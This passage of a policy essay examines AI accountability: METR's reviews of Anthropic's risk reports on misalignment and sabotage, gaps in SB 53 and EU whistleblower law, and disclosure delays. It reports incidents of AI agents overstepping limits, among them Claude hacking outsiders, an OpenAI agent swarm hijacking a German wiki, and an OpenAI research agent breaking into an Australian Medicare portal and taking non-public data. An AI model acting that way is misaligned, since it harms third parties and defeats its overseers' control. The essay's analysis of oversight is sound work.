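METR had raised similar concerns before. In February Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim. In March METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

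Reviewers can also catch honest errors. During an earlier review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover that its staff had miscommunicated about its training methods. A penalty for lying would not have uncovered this, because nobody knew about the error.

### Why a weak report is hard to punish

To bring a case against Anthropic under SB 53 using METR's review, Attorney General Bonta would have to show that Anthropic's claim of low risk was materially false or misleading. But METR, his obvious expert witness, would testify that the claim was probably true. Even if the risk had turned out to be high, Anthropic could say that it had made the claim in good faith, explained its reasons and listed its doubts. Bonta would then have to argue that its judgment was unreasonable, in a field with no settled methods.

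Bonta would have a slightly better argument about the missing examples. SB 53 covers statements that are true but deceptive, and METR thought the full evidence looked worse than the public evidence. He could argue that a company may redact sensitive details but may not leave readers with a more favorable impression than its own. Anthropic would reply that it told readers it had redacted material, showed that material to METR and let METR publish its criticism, which companies that want to deceive people seldom do.

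SB 53's ban on false claims of compliance might not help either, because it covers only the company's frontier AI framework. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it has a separate compliance framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company needs the flexibility. If SB 53's rule on frameworks applies only to the compliance framework, a company could break a promise in its more ambitious policy without violating that rule.

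Calvin's list also includes a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. But a prosecutor could hardly prove that "best understood as" was a lie, because it introduces an interpretation. (Section 1001 also covers statements to Congress only in limited settings, such as a committee's investigation.)

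The underlying problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are discussing how to audit companies before agreeing on what an auditor would check.

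Some laws do punish companies for poor evidence. The FTC can act against a company that advertises a claim without a reasonable basis, though that rule is harder to apply to a long technical report full of caveats. The EU's AI Act offers a more promising basis for action, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods. The Commission could argue that a weak assessment breaches that duty even if every sentence in it is true. It would have to show that better methods existed, and could start with METR's criticisms.

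The review could also save the AI Office some work, because officials can learn from it that Anthropic holds examples that make its monitoring look worse. They could request those specific examples under Article 91. If Anthropic left one out, the Commission could punish it for a false or incomplete answer, which would be much easier than proving that a risk assessment was too optimistic.

### Better access and more redactions

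Anthropic had begun to give METR better access by the time the misalignment review came out on 20 October, but the review had started under the older terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it would also let outsiders examine safety evidence that it could not publish, and let them report their conclusions. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions but gave up its veto over publication.

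METR published its first results from this closer access on 5 November. They are about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so they do not update the October review of misalignment. They do, however, show how the new terms work.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | AI's effect on Anthropic's research |
| Evidence METR could use | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
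| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No, under the new terms |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had much more information in November but could show the public a smaller share of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but a company would also give it if the evidence were embarrassing. As a partial safeguard, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

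A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This gave officials something more specific to follow up, because it is easier to establish whether a model has crossed a written threshold than whether "risk is low". But a plausible crossing falls well short of proof of a false statement, and Anthropic can revise its thresholds, as it did for automated research in the August report.

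### Can METR afford to annoy Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

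Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could not use a court order or a fine to get it back. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, so Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks fails on the most important point. METR also needs the company's permission, unlike the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road.

METR's published reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It said publicly that Anthropic's report was far from adequate while Anthropic still held a veto, and Anthropic would look terrible if it ended METR's access after such a review. Depending on Anthropic for access could still affect which questions METR asks, how hard it presses for a document and how it words a finding, and outsiders cannot measure that effect. Gyges is probably right that METR cannot replace a regulator, but he undervalues a critic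 who has read the internal report. State-assigned evaluators, as California's AB 1 proposes, would at least not need the company's goodwill to get access.

### Which insiders the law protects

Employees know things that a company may never show a reviewer. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a problem, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The contract rule responds to practices like OpenAI's. Until 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

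SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a fired employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

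These rules leave out many of the people most likely to know about a safety problem. The contractor whose biology test found a danger is not an employee, and neither are METR's six people at Anthropic. An engineer who builds products is an employee but may have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers that engineer, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law.

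The EU's protection is broader. The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. It lets people send encrypted, anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can reply with questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Protected | Protected |
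| Other employees | Not protected, though California's general law may help | Protected |
| Contractors | Not protected | Protected |
| People who have left the company | Unclear | Protected |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Protected in limited cases, such as an imminent danger or officials' failure to act |

The directive also covers weak risk assessments better than SB 53 does. Its definition of a breach includes acts and omissions that "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules, so an employee who thinks a risk assessment is honest but superficial has a decent case for protection. Under SB 53, the same employee would have to describe the assessment as a violation or as a specific and substantial danger, and it may be neither.

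However, the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and most of the people who know about frontier models work in the United States. An engineer whom OpenAI fires in San Francisco probably cannot use the directive to get the job back. For US workers, the AI Office's tool offers secrecy more than legal protection. That secrecy is less useful if only four people saw a test result, because the company could more easily guess who reported it.

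Neither law provides rewards for whistleblowers. Someone who reports securities fraud to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. A safety researcher at a frontier developer may be risking a very large salary, so a reward could matter as much as a right to sue.

Some employees have gone to journalists instead. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company confirmed it only after a Reuters report, in which unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks. SB 53 would not have protected them for talking to Reuters.

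Others leave, as Joe Benton did in August when he quit Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He will know which questions to ask a developer, but he would be an awkward choice to judge his former colleagues. An official could not open a case with his essay because it is a general warning.

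### Three months before Canberra knew

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows what can happen when no outsider can notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
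| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach | 92 |

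The agent took non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The greater danger of the delay was that, for almost three months, anyone else who found the portal's flaw could have used it to run commands without a password. Once officials learned of the breach, they also had to worry that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

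OpenAI's email does not look like a false statement. It described what the model had done and offered evidence and a briefing. But the company called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for public tips, where it waited almost 36 hours for a daily check. A ban on false statements does not address this problem, because a truthful message can still fail as a disclosure if it reaches the wrong people under a dull heading.

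A reporting deadline would have helped with part of the delay. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. That report would have gone to New York, though, not to Services Australia. The preceding 54 days are harder to shorten, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look sooner.

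An OpenAI employee who learned of the breach in August and wanted to warn Australia would have had little protection. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general and federal authorities but does not mention foreign governments. The employee would also have struggled to argue that the breach was a catastrophic risk, because it hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

Australia now plans its own AI regulator, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported, and the government has promised "significant penalties". According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), new laws are expected from 2027 and may include a duty to report breaches. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review but did not publish the review's findings.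 One recommendation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behavior as well as hacking.

The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offense. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offense for AI agents would make the developer prove that its precautions were adequate, and prosecutors would not need to prove that it had made a false written statement.
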